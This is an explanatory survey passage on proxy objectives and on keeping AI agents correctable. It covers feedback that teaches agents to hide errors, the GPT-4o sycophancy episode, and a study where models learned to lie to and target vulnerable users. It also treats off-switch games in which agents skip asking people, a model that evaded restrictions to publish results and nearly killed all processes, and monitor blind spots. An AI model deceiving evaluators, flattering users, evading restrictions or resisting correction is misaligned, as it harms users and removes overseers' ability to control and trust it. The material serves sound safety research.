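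A gold model is a trained network too, so it can also be wrong about unusual answers. As optimization pushes a language model further from its starting version, its answers may become as different from the gold model's training data as they are from the proxy's. Gao and colleagues warn that the gold model and the proxy may share errors, so results from this set-up might not transfer. If both score the same strange answers too highly, the gold score will peak later than real people's approval would, and a developer who relied on it would stop optimizing too late.

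## What must be true of people and agents for correction to work?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for repeated correction (Theorem 3, applied again after every interval δ) holds only if people notice the damage, know what they want and return in time, and if the agent obeys. Some of these assumptions become less likely to hold as the agent becomes more capable, because it can then affect what people see and want.

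### Seeing the damage

Neth objects that people who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy, because they could tell the agent to maximize true utility and then not intervene.

Correction can work partly because people can measure some things only slowly. A platform could interview a few hundred users about their well-being every month, but a training algorithm needs a score for every recommendation. People can therefore correct an agent using information that would take too much time and money to build into its objective.

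The information still has to be fairly accurate. At the start, quality on the imaginary platform is 1.5 times as sensitive as well-being. If people overestimate well-being's sensitivity by more than 50%, they will include watch time and well-being in the proxy and leave out quality. The agent may then move a unit of resource from quality to well-being, which lowers true utility from 8.585 to 8.51. Updating the proxy more often won't help if people make the same mistake each time.

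Neth's own rule, to stop when things get worse, requires less of people, but he concedes that even the direction of change can be hard to know, partly because harm may come late. Suppose the platform's agent lowers well-being by 0.1 a day, as before, and people's information about true utility is always two weeks old. Utility peaks around day 6, but people don't see the first drop until day 21. By then utility is 8.30, lower than when the agent started, even though they checked every day and reacted at once.

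People also need to know why utility is falling. Neth considers this a difficult problem because outside events can lower utility too. On its first day, the platform's agent raises true utility by about 0.16. If a recession lowers utility by 0.3 that day, people see a net loss and may switch off an agent that was helping. Outside events that raise utility can also hide the harm an agent is doing.

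A platform can often separate these causes by running the agent for some users and not for others. This comparison works less well for community well-being, which both groups share, and it can only show differences in things the platform measures.

### Judging from a partial view

The agent's own actions can also determine what people see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies feedback from human evaluators who see only part of what an agent did. In its main example, an AI assistant tries to install software and can keep error messages out of the log.

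As an example with invented numbers, suppose that leaving the computer untouched is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and one with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10 percent chance that it hid an error. She values the empty log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Because she prefers this to the visible error at −5, training on her judgments teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

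Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. How good an agent looks equals how good it is, plus whatever people overestimate, minus whatever they underestimate. An agent that training has made look as good as possible must look at least as good as the best possible agent. If it is actually worse, people must either overestimate it more than they do the best one or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, where the agent gives up some real value to make its good work visible, for example by filling the log with needless detail. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

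Designers can try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. If they know what she believes when she sees an empty log, they can interpret her judgments in light of that belief. Lang and colleagues show in small experiments that this can improve results. In some cases, the feedback then determines the true values up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

In other realistic cases, no amount of feedback is enough. Suppose nobody on the platform can see well-being, and everyone assumes it hasn't changed. Their comparisons of states will depend only on watch time and quality, so they will be the same whether well-being has a weight of 0, 1 or 10 in true utility. Even designers who model these beliefs perfectly can't learn anything about the weight from these comparisons.

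An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly could judge it correctly without seeing anything. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that studying the agent itself can partly make up for a poor view of its results.

### When ratings become part of the objective

Feedback can fail even when people see everything that concerns them. If developers train an agent on people's ratings, the ratings become a proxy, and the agent can raise them without making anyone better off. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT.

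The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One change in the update was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

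Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update.

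| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began the release |
| Friday 25 | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The trial couldn't easily have caught the problem, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much they used the model. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on all of these. The testers' unease was the one warning that didn't depend on users' approval, and OpenAI has since said it should have paid closer attention to it. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let some users try new versions early, and to block a release over this kind of concern even when the metrics are good.

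The episode is weaker evidence about the effect of ratings alone, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI also calls its account of the causes an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

Correction worked here, in about five days. OpenAI had kept the earlier model, and the fault was easy to see. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring the old version could not undo decisions users had already made on bad advice. According to that post, as quoted in a forum thread also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

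### Harm to a few users

A fault that affects everyone soon attracts complaints. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped improving.

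The conversations covered four situations, with 128,000 different starting points in all.

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | Advice that led them to try it and enjoy it | To leave out the risks |
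| Discussing politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then changed the first situation so that most users preferred honest advice and a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

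Correction is much harder in this case. If the model harms all of the 2 percent and nobody else, a person who reads 100 conversations at random has about a 13 percent chance of finding no harmful ones. The average rating doesn't reveal the problem either, because the harmed users are satisfied. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and with 2 percent of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

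Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data had little effect on the harm, even when they made up 75 percent of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking situation, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and began talking users out of travelling, which the second model was less likely to flag as harmful.

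Williams and colleagues built their simulated users to reward these behaviours, so the experiment doesn't show how common such users are or how strongly real ratings would reward the behaviour. They accept that the simulated users are not representative, and they call the third situation unrealistic. But they argue that the problem could arise even if only a small minority of real users reacted similarly, which is plausible for flattery and for errors users can't see. They also found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

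They also distinguish users from paid evaluators. A model usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses, though it can still exploit weaknesses that most evaluators share. Developers can therefore prevent some of this exploitation by having someone other than the user judge the answer, but they then lose the information that only the user has.

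### Preferences the agent can change

Correction also assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption. In their model, the way a person judges outcomes can change over time, including as a result of the agent's actions.

They give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially objects, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An agent that maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

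Asking Bob for corrections won't help once he has changed, because he will ask for more of the same. The same problem could arise on the imaginary platform if the agent lowers well-being to 0 and users gradually stop caring about it. They would be worse off by their original preferences but better off by their new ones, so they would tell the agent to continue even though they see everything and report honestly.

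Going by people's original preferences would protect Bob, because he wasn't a conspiracy theorist when the agent learned what he wanted. If he had been, the agent would keep showing him conspiracy theories and wouldn't help him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. The same difficulty arises when a person asks an assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food and later asks for some, since it isn't obvious which request should count.

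Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, including those of the person's earlier, present and later selves. All eight have flaws. Some encourage influence people would not want, and others are so cautious that the agent may do nothing in many situations. Mathematics alone can't determine which influence is legitimate, because the same numbers could describe Bob's conversion or a change he would be glad of. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences.

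People's approval after the fact is a poor guide to correcting the objective if the agent may have shaped that approval. Judgments they made beforehand, or those of people who have not used the system, provide a partial check.

### Will the agent accept correction?

An agent that cares only about its current proxy has a reason to disobey an OFF command. People should send OFF when the platform reaches its best state, (3, 3, 3), where the proxy score is 6. But if well-being can fall to 0, the agent could still raise the proxy score to 7.05, so obeying would mean giving up 1.05.

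*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about the objective can remove this conflict. In the game, a robot tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that person wants. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off has a utility of 0.

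*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the game with an example from a 2019 book by Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, which is 8 more than booking without asking, because Alice prevents the bad bookings.

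Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person always chooses what is best for her, a robot does at least as well by asking her as by acting or switching itself off. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, but the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. For example, if the robot thinks a booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5. An agent that learns from each correction may therefore have less and less to gain from accepting the next one.

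The result depends on Alice answering correctly. Neth supposes that with some small probability ε she gives the wrong answer, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. For the confident Rob, asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This is less than 40 if ε is more than about 1.2 percent, so Rob books without asking. The same calculation for the less confident Rob gives 18 − 26ε.

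| What Rob thinks the booking is worth | Book at once | Ask, if Alice is never wrong | Error rate above which Rob won't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error. They say a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't give the child an off switch, and they calculate how a robot's willingness to wait depends on its uncertainty and the person's reliability. The disagreement is about how reassuring the theorem is once people make mistakes.

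Rob is right to ignore an unreliable answer if its initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers turned to uncertain agents because they couldn't write down the right objective, and Neth argues that the right initial beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify. An agent that starts out almost certain of something false will overrule people for what it considers good reasons. Designers could try to build an agent that never suspects people of giving wrong answers, but Neth doubts that anyone would use it for important work, since many tasks require a realistic understanding of people.

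He also argues that some agents may not want the information. The off-switch result resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer to avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Exact updating also takes too much computation in many realistic problems, so a sensible agent should have some doubt that it will update correctly.

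Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to decision rules of this kind. His argument shows that uncertainty about the objective doesn't guarantee obedience, but not how often real systems will disobey. Neth replies that wrong answers are common in ordinary life, and that a single refusal could be enough to cause lasting harm if the action is irreversible.

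An agent may also have a reason to act alone when the person is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a person who wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system. The agent doesn't know which system she has, but it knows which one its own code is for. New code would crash the old system. If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one. This prevents the crash but also blocks old code that would have worked on the old system. When both follow the best joint strategy, the agent sometimes acts without asking. Here the person would do better if the agent could tell her which code it had.

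As for existing systems, Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

### Acting in time

On the platform, people had about 17 days before the agent left them worse off than at the start. If the agent worked 24 times as fast, they would have about 17 hours.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which people acted quickly but too late. OpenAI was testing an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. One task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. But the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those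 instead. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that should have prevented this, where earlier models had given up.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by another company's AI model. The leak did little harm, and arguably some good, because it revealed a way to train small models faster. Correction can stop further disclosure, but it can't make people forget what they have read, so closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had published private data.

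After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and changed its safeguards. Many existing controls examine one action at a time and block it, allow it or ask the user. OpenAI found that a long series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is evading a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

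The platform shows why the whole sequence matters. A rule against lowering well-being by more than 0.2 in one day would never stop an agent that lowers it by 0.1 a day. A rule that pauses the agent once well-being is 0.5 below its starting value would stop it on about the fifth day.

An automatic pause also frees people from having to react at the agent's speed. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the monitor shortens the interval δ, while people can take as long as they need to decide what happens next. This works only for damage the monitor detects. OpenAI's monitor checks for breaches of restrictions and safety limits, so an agent that followed every rule while slowly making users lonelier might not trigger it.

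OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no figures, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the reruns. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine, and only a timeout kept the command from running.

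OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. It had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt people less often. Fewer interruptions make the model more useful and may keep users from approving every alert out of habit. But each adjustment risks letting through an action that a person would have wanted to stop.

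## Can preservation and correction be combined, and what does each cost?

Preservation blocks any improvement that would change an attribute the objective leaves out. Correction allows such improvements, but people have to update the objective in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that neither remedy alone is sure to reach the best feasible state, and they prove that the two together do reach it.

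### One trade at a time

The combined procedure (Proposition 5) works in rounds:

1. People find the attribute with the highest sensitivity and the one with the lowest.
2. They send the agent a proxy that names only these two. It is true utility with every other attribute frozen at its current value.
3. The agent raises this proxy while holding all the other attributes where they are.
4. People look at the new state and choose a new pair.

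On the imaginary platform, one round is enough. At the start, watch time has the highest sensitivity (0.361) and well-being the lowest (0.120), so the agent maximizes their sum, a + c, while quality stays at 3. Quality uses 8 of the 24 resource units, and the agent splits the other 16 evenly between watch time and well-being. This brings the platform to (3, 3, 3), with a utility of 9. The agent then stops by itself, because shifting more resources between the two would not raise the proxy.

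One round is enough only because quality started at its best level. Suppose instead that watch time, quality and well-being start with 4, 6 and 14 units of resource.

| Round | Attributes named | Resource used by a, b and c | True utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4, 6, 14 | 8.392 |
| 1 | a and c | 9, 6, 9 | 8.925 |
| 2 | a and b | 7.5, 7.5, 9 | 8.984 |
| 3 | a and c | 8.25, 7.5, 8.25 | 8.996 |

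The best state gives each attribute 8 units. After the first round, the largest error is 2 units, and each further round halves it.

The proof has three steps:

1. By Proposition 2, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility, so utility never falls from one round to the next. Since it can't exceed the best feasible value, it must level off.
2. Where it levels off, all the resource is in use and all sensitivities are equal. Otherwise, another round would raise utility again.
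3. Call this state s* and the shared sensitivity α. For any other feasible state s′,

U(s′) − U(s*) ≤ Σ (s′ᵢ − s*ᵢ) · ∂U/∂sᵢ = α · Σ (s′ᵢ − s*ᵢ) · ∂C/∂sᵢ ≤ 0,

so no feasible state is better than s*.

The last step assumes that U is concave and C is convex, which roughly means that each further unit of an attribute adds no more value than the one before and uses at least as many resources. Without these assumptions, the rounds could end in a state that no small trade would improve but a large change would.

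The published proof also doesn't account for the lower bounds, and these can stall the procedure. Suppose well-being can't fall below 3.585, its starting level. It is still the least sensitive attribute, so people name it along with watch time, and the agent can't free any resource. Utility stays at 8.585, although a trade between quality and watch time would raise it to 8.755. People can avoid this by skipping any attribute that is already at its lower bound.

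### What the combination requires

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result needs the assumptions of both remedies, and that each assumption is hard to satisfy in practice. For preservation, the agent must hold every unmentioned attribute constant. For correction, people must see the state of the world and know the sensitivities, and the agent must accept each new proxy.

The proof doesn't seem to need all the conditions that correction alone required, though. Correction alone needed frequent visits and an efficient agent, because the agent could lower unmentioned attributes between visits. If the agent can't change those attributes, people can wait as long as they like between visits. On the platform, people who return after 60 days find utility at 9, compared with 4.73 under correction alone.

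Combining the two also makes mistakes about sensitivity less harmful. If people wrongly name quality and well-being, utility still rises to 8.64, but with correction alone the same mistake could lower it.

Neth objects that people who can measure everything hardly need a proxy. His objection applies here too, because the most and least sensitive attributes change from round to round. He adds that the agent must hold constant some attributes that perhaps nobody can measure, and that the result assumes compactness.

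The objection about compactness is the easiest to answer. Compressing the platform's utility into a scale from 0 to 1 violates compactness, but the agent makes the same trades and still ends at (3, 3, 3).

The objections about measurement are more serious. People can avoid having to rank the sensitivities by trading each pair of attributes in turn. On the platform, trading a with b, then b with c, then a with c raises utility to 8.984. But people must still know how much a unit of one attribute in the pair is worth compared with a unit of the other, and the agent must still detect any change in the third attribute.

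Even imperfect preservation gives people more time. If the agent can't hold well-being constant but can slow its decline from 0.1 to 0.01 a day, people have about 170 days, instead of 17, before they are worse off than at the start.

### Asking before changing anything

A less demanding combination starts with strict preservation and relaxes it one permission at a time. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that sorts the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent leaves the last group unchanged until the user gives permission.

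In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and leaves it dirty. Other routes require opening a door or moving boxes that may contain something fragile. Asking the user about every feature would be tedious, so the robot ignores any feature it would have no reason to change whatever the user said, such as a door that isn't on any useful route.

If the robot may ask about only k of the remaining features, it chooses them by minimax regret, the rule that Regan and Boutilier use to choose policies. The regret of a set of questions is how much worse the robot might do than if it had asked the best set of the same size. The robot picks the set whose largest possible regret is smallest.

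Here is a small invented case. The robot has four routes and may ask about two features.

| Route | Minutes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The long way round | 10 | Nothing |
| Through the door | 5 | The door |
| Across the carpet | 3 | The carpet |
| Across the carpet, moving the box | 2 | The carpet and the box |

For each pair of questions, we look for the user's preferences that would make the robot regret its choice most.

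| Robot asks about | Worst case | Minutes it takes | Minutes with the best questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and box | It may change only the door | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Carpet and door | It may change only the carpet and the box | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Box and door | It may change only the carpet and the box | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door, even though its fastest route changes the carpet and the box. If it used a greedy method that starts from the fastest route, it would ask about the box instead of the door and could lose 5 minutes.

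Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a greedy one of this kind in a simulated office with ten randomly placed carpets. Over 1,500 trials, their method always found a set of questions with the smallest possible maximum regret. The greedy method did almost as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets or nearly all, but fell behind when there were many possible sets to choose from.

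In this design, a poor choice of questions can't make the robot less safe, because approximations in the calculation affect what the robot asks, not what it is allowed to change. If the robot already has a safe route, bad questions only waste the user's time. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), addresses the case where it doesn't. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

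The method assumes that the agent has a complete model of its world, so it can't lock a feature that the model leaves out. Permission to change a feature can also be too broad. On the platform, an agent that treats well-being as locked reaches a utility of 8.755. Suppose it asks whether it may lower well-being, and people agree because a small decrease would help. If they set no limit, the agent lowers well-being as far as it can, and utility falls to 7.05 if the lower bound is 0. If they let well-being fall only to 3, the agent reaches (3, 3, 3). Zhang and colleagues mention permissions with limits, such as moving a box only a short distance, but leave them out of their main analysis.

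### Acting before the instructions arrive

Preservation can also keep later correction useful. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) model an agent that has to start work before it knows its true objective. They compare it to a restaurant that prepares for a range of customers before anyone has ordered.

The agent begins with a probability for each possible objective. At a random time t, a person reveals the true one, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as it can. The expected value of the agent's behaviour, counting both periods, is

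(1 − γ) · E[Σ γⁱ · R̄(sᵢ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ)],

where the sum runs from step 0 to step t. R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, γ is the discount factor, and sₜ is the state when the instructions arrive. POWER(s) measures how much reward the agent could still collect after leaving state s, averaged over the possible objectives and scaled to a single step. The agent therefore has to balance doing well by its current best guess against remaining able to do well by whatever people eventually ask for.

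How it should balance them depends on how long it expects to wait. Suppose the instructions have the same probability p of arriving at each step, so the expected delay is 1/p steps. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent should then maximize

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s),

where V̄(s) is the most reward it could collect from state s onward, averaged over the possible objectives. It should discount each future step by (1 − p)γ instead of γ.

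For example, suppose a robot waiting for instructions can leave a machine intact or break it. If the machine is intact, R̄ is 1 and V̄ is 50. Breaking the machine gets it out of the way, which raises R̄ to 2, but the robot can no longer do some of the tasks people might request, so V̄ drops to 40.

| Expected delay | p | R′ with machine intact | R′ with machine broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.2 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
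| 20 steps | 0.05 | 3.45 | 3.9 |

The robot leaves the machine intact if it expects its instructions in fewer than 11 steps, and breaks it if it expects to wait longer. So the less often people plan to correct an agent, the less reason it has to preserve options for them. This is worrying because damage done by an agent that people rarely check may go unnoticed.

The same result suggests how strong a penalty for side effects should be. Turner and colleagues show that the agent can subtract a penalty equal to p/(1 − p) times the ability it loses compared with doing nothing. This factor is 1/9 for an expected delay of 10 steps and 1/99 for a delay of 100. Designers who can estimate when they will next correct the agent therefore don't have to set the penalty's strength entirely by trial and error.

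Turner and colleagues also tested whether attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, keeps an agent ready for new instructions. They used two gridworlds, one with a crate the agent could push into a corner and one with a person it could bump into, and revealed the true objective at step 10. They tried 1,000 random objectives in each. The agent with the penalty did better than an ordinary agent on 78 percent of the objectives in the crate gridworld but on only 49 percent in the other. Turner and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

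When the true objective penalized the side effect, the cautious agent led by 472 points in one game and 495 in the other. When that objective was reversed, the agent trailed by only 2 and 20 points, having kept the ability to pursue an objective or its opposite.

The main danger is that the formula rewards an agent for gaining power as well as for keeping it. In the model, the agent can't affect when the instructions arrive. But Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might be able to prevent people from correcting it, or move so far away that they can't easily reach it.

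The agent also needs reasonable initial probabilities, which they acknowledge are hard to specify. On the platform, resources can move back to well-being whenever people ask, so the agent's future abilities hardly depend on the current state. It should therefore maximize the average objective. If the designers think well-being's weight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average weight is 0.5, and the agent ends at a utility of 8.79. If none of the objectives the designers consider includes well-being, the agent drives well-being to its lower bound.

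### What each remedy costs

Preservation and correction require different things of people and agents, and the combination doesn't remove all of these costs.

| | Preservation | Correction | Both (Proposition 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must measure | Changes in everything the objective leaves out | Which attributes matter most now, or at least whether utility is falling | Both |
| Who must measure it | The agent, all the time | People, at every visit | The agent between visits and people at each visit |
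| Human time | Mostly before the agent starts | Regular visits, and more of them for a faster agent | One visit per round, with no deadline |
| Value forgone | Improvements that would change an unmentioned attribute | Whatever the agent destroys before people return | None in the long run, if the assumptions hold |
| Worst case | The agent misses a change, or preserves a bad state | The agent does irreversible damage between visits | The agent fails to hold an attribute that people aren't checking |
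| Dependence on the agent's cooperation | It must not evade the restriction | It must accept new objectives and OFF | It must do both |

The platform example shows roughly how much these failures matter. The next table assumes no attribute can fall below 0. Utility starts at 8.585 and falls to 7.05 when an agent is told to maximize a + b with no remedy.

| Remedy | Utility if it works | Example of failure | Utility after failure |
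|---|---|---|---|
| Name every attribute | 9 | Well-being gets a tenth of its proper weight | 7.22 |
| Hold well-being constant | 8.755 | The agent can't detect changes in well-being | 7.05 |
| Correct the objective | 9.00 after 6 days | People first return after 30 days | 7.57 |
| Trade watch time with well-being and hold quality | 9 | The agent can't detect changes in quality | 7.05 |
| Ask permission to lower well-being to 3 | 9 | People give permission without a limit | 7.05 |
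| Maximize the average of several possible objectives | 8.79 | None of them includes well-being | 7.05 |

Preservation would be more valuable in many real cases than these figures suggest, because in this example the platform can always move resources back to well-being. If unhappy users left for good, a late correction could stop further losses but not bring those users back. So it makes sense to preserve attributes that people couldn't restore, and rely more on correction for those they could.

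### When neither remedy's conditions hold

When the agent can't keep the unmentioned attributes constant and no one can work out the sensitivities, people can still limit how far the agent optimizes.

Neth's chill optimization, in which people stop the agent once things seem to be getting worse, needs the least information. He thinks it suits public policy, although legal or institutional reasons might keep a failing policy in place. An AI agent must also let people switch it off, but Neth considers ensuring this arguably more tractable than finding the best proxy for every state.

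This rule takes effect only after harm has begun. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead calculates when to stop from an estimate of how far the proxy might differ from the true reward. The total reward is a weighted sum of the agent's occupancies (how often it takes each action in each state), so every reward function has a direction in which it increases fastest. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how much the two rewards differ. If θ is 0, they rank all policies in the same order.

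At first, the agent can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is under 90 degrees. Eventually the agent reaches the limit of what is possible and has to turn and follow it. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction. Once its path is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true reward falls.

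Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop the agent when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the gain per unit of distance when the agent moves straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30 degrees, the agent should stop when it gains less than half as much per unit of distance as it would by moving in that direction.

To see why, suppose the agent's path is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, so the proxy reward rises by cos φ · ‖R‖ per unit of distance. The true reward's direction could be as much as φ + θ from the path, so the true reward is sure to rise only if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently, if cos φ > sin θ.

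The same geometry applies to the platform because its utility is a sum of attributes. The directions of a + b and a + b + c are about 35 degrees apart. Suppose the agent follows its original path, where it first evens out watch time and quality and then splits what it takes from well-being.

| Angle people assume | Well-being when the agent stops | True utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 3.585 (it never starts) | 8.585 |
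| 35.3° (correct) | 3.23 | 8.96 |
| 20° | 2.30 | 8.81 |
| 10° | 1.41 | 8.24 |

With the correct angle θ, the agent stops slightly before the best state. If the estimate is too high, people miss the benefit, and if it is much too low, they end up worse off than at the start. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if θ is too small, the method may in the worst case fail to prevent any overoptimization.

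They prove that if θ is large enough and each further unit of distance brings a smaller proxy gain, the rule picks the stopping point on the path with the highest worst-case true reward, meaning the lowest reward given by any reward function within θ of the proxy. In tests in small simulated worlds, optimizing the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3 percent of experiments, and the rule prevented every such fall.

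Stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The rule stops as soon as any one of the possible true rewards might fall, even though most of the others would still rise. Larger angles generally led to larger losses. The method also has to estimate occupancy, which can take a lot of computation in a large world.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the stopping rule to decide when the agent needs more information about the true reward. At that point, the agent could ask people for a correction and then continue, so they would only have to step in when the proxy was no longer a reliable guide.

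Another way to limit optimization is to use a *quantilizer*, an idea that Cross and colleagues trace to a 2016 proposal by Taylor. The agent selects an action from the top q share, ranked by proxy score, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Cross and colleagues argue that designs like this are worth pursuing because good training before release may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose an agent has 10,000 possible actions, and the one with the highest proxy score is disastrous. An agent that maximizes the proxy will take it. A quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 10 percent will take it with probability 1 in 1,000. In general, a quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q is at most 1/q times as likely to take any given action as an agent that chooses at random from the whole list. A smaller q gives a higher average proxy score but less protection.

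A quantilizer helps with rare errors, such as the narrow spike in the proxy that Cross and colleagues construct, but it helps much less when the proxy omits an attribute. Suppose the platform's possible plans would lower well-being to levels spread evenly between 3.585 and −10. The plans that lower it most score highest on a + b, so every plan in the top tenth takes well-being below −8.6 and utility below −1.4. If the plans lower well-being only to levels between 3.585 and 2, the quantilizer achieves an average utility of about 8.69. The protection depends mostly on the list of plans, so somebody has to make sure that few of them are harmful.

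Risk also adds up over repeated decisions. If each decision has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions has about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one.
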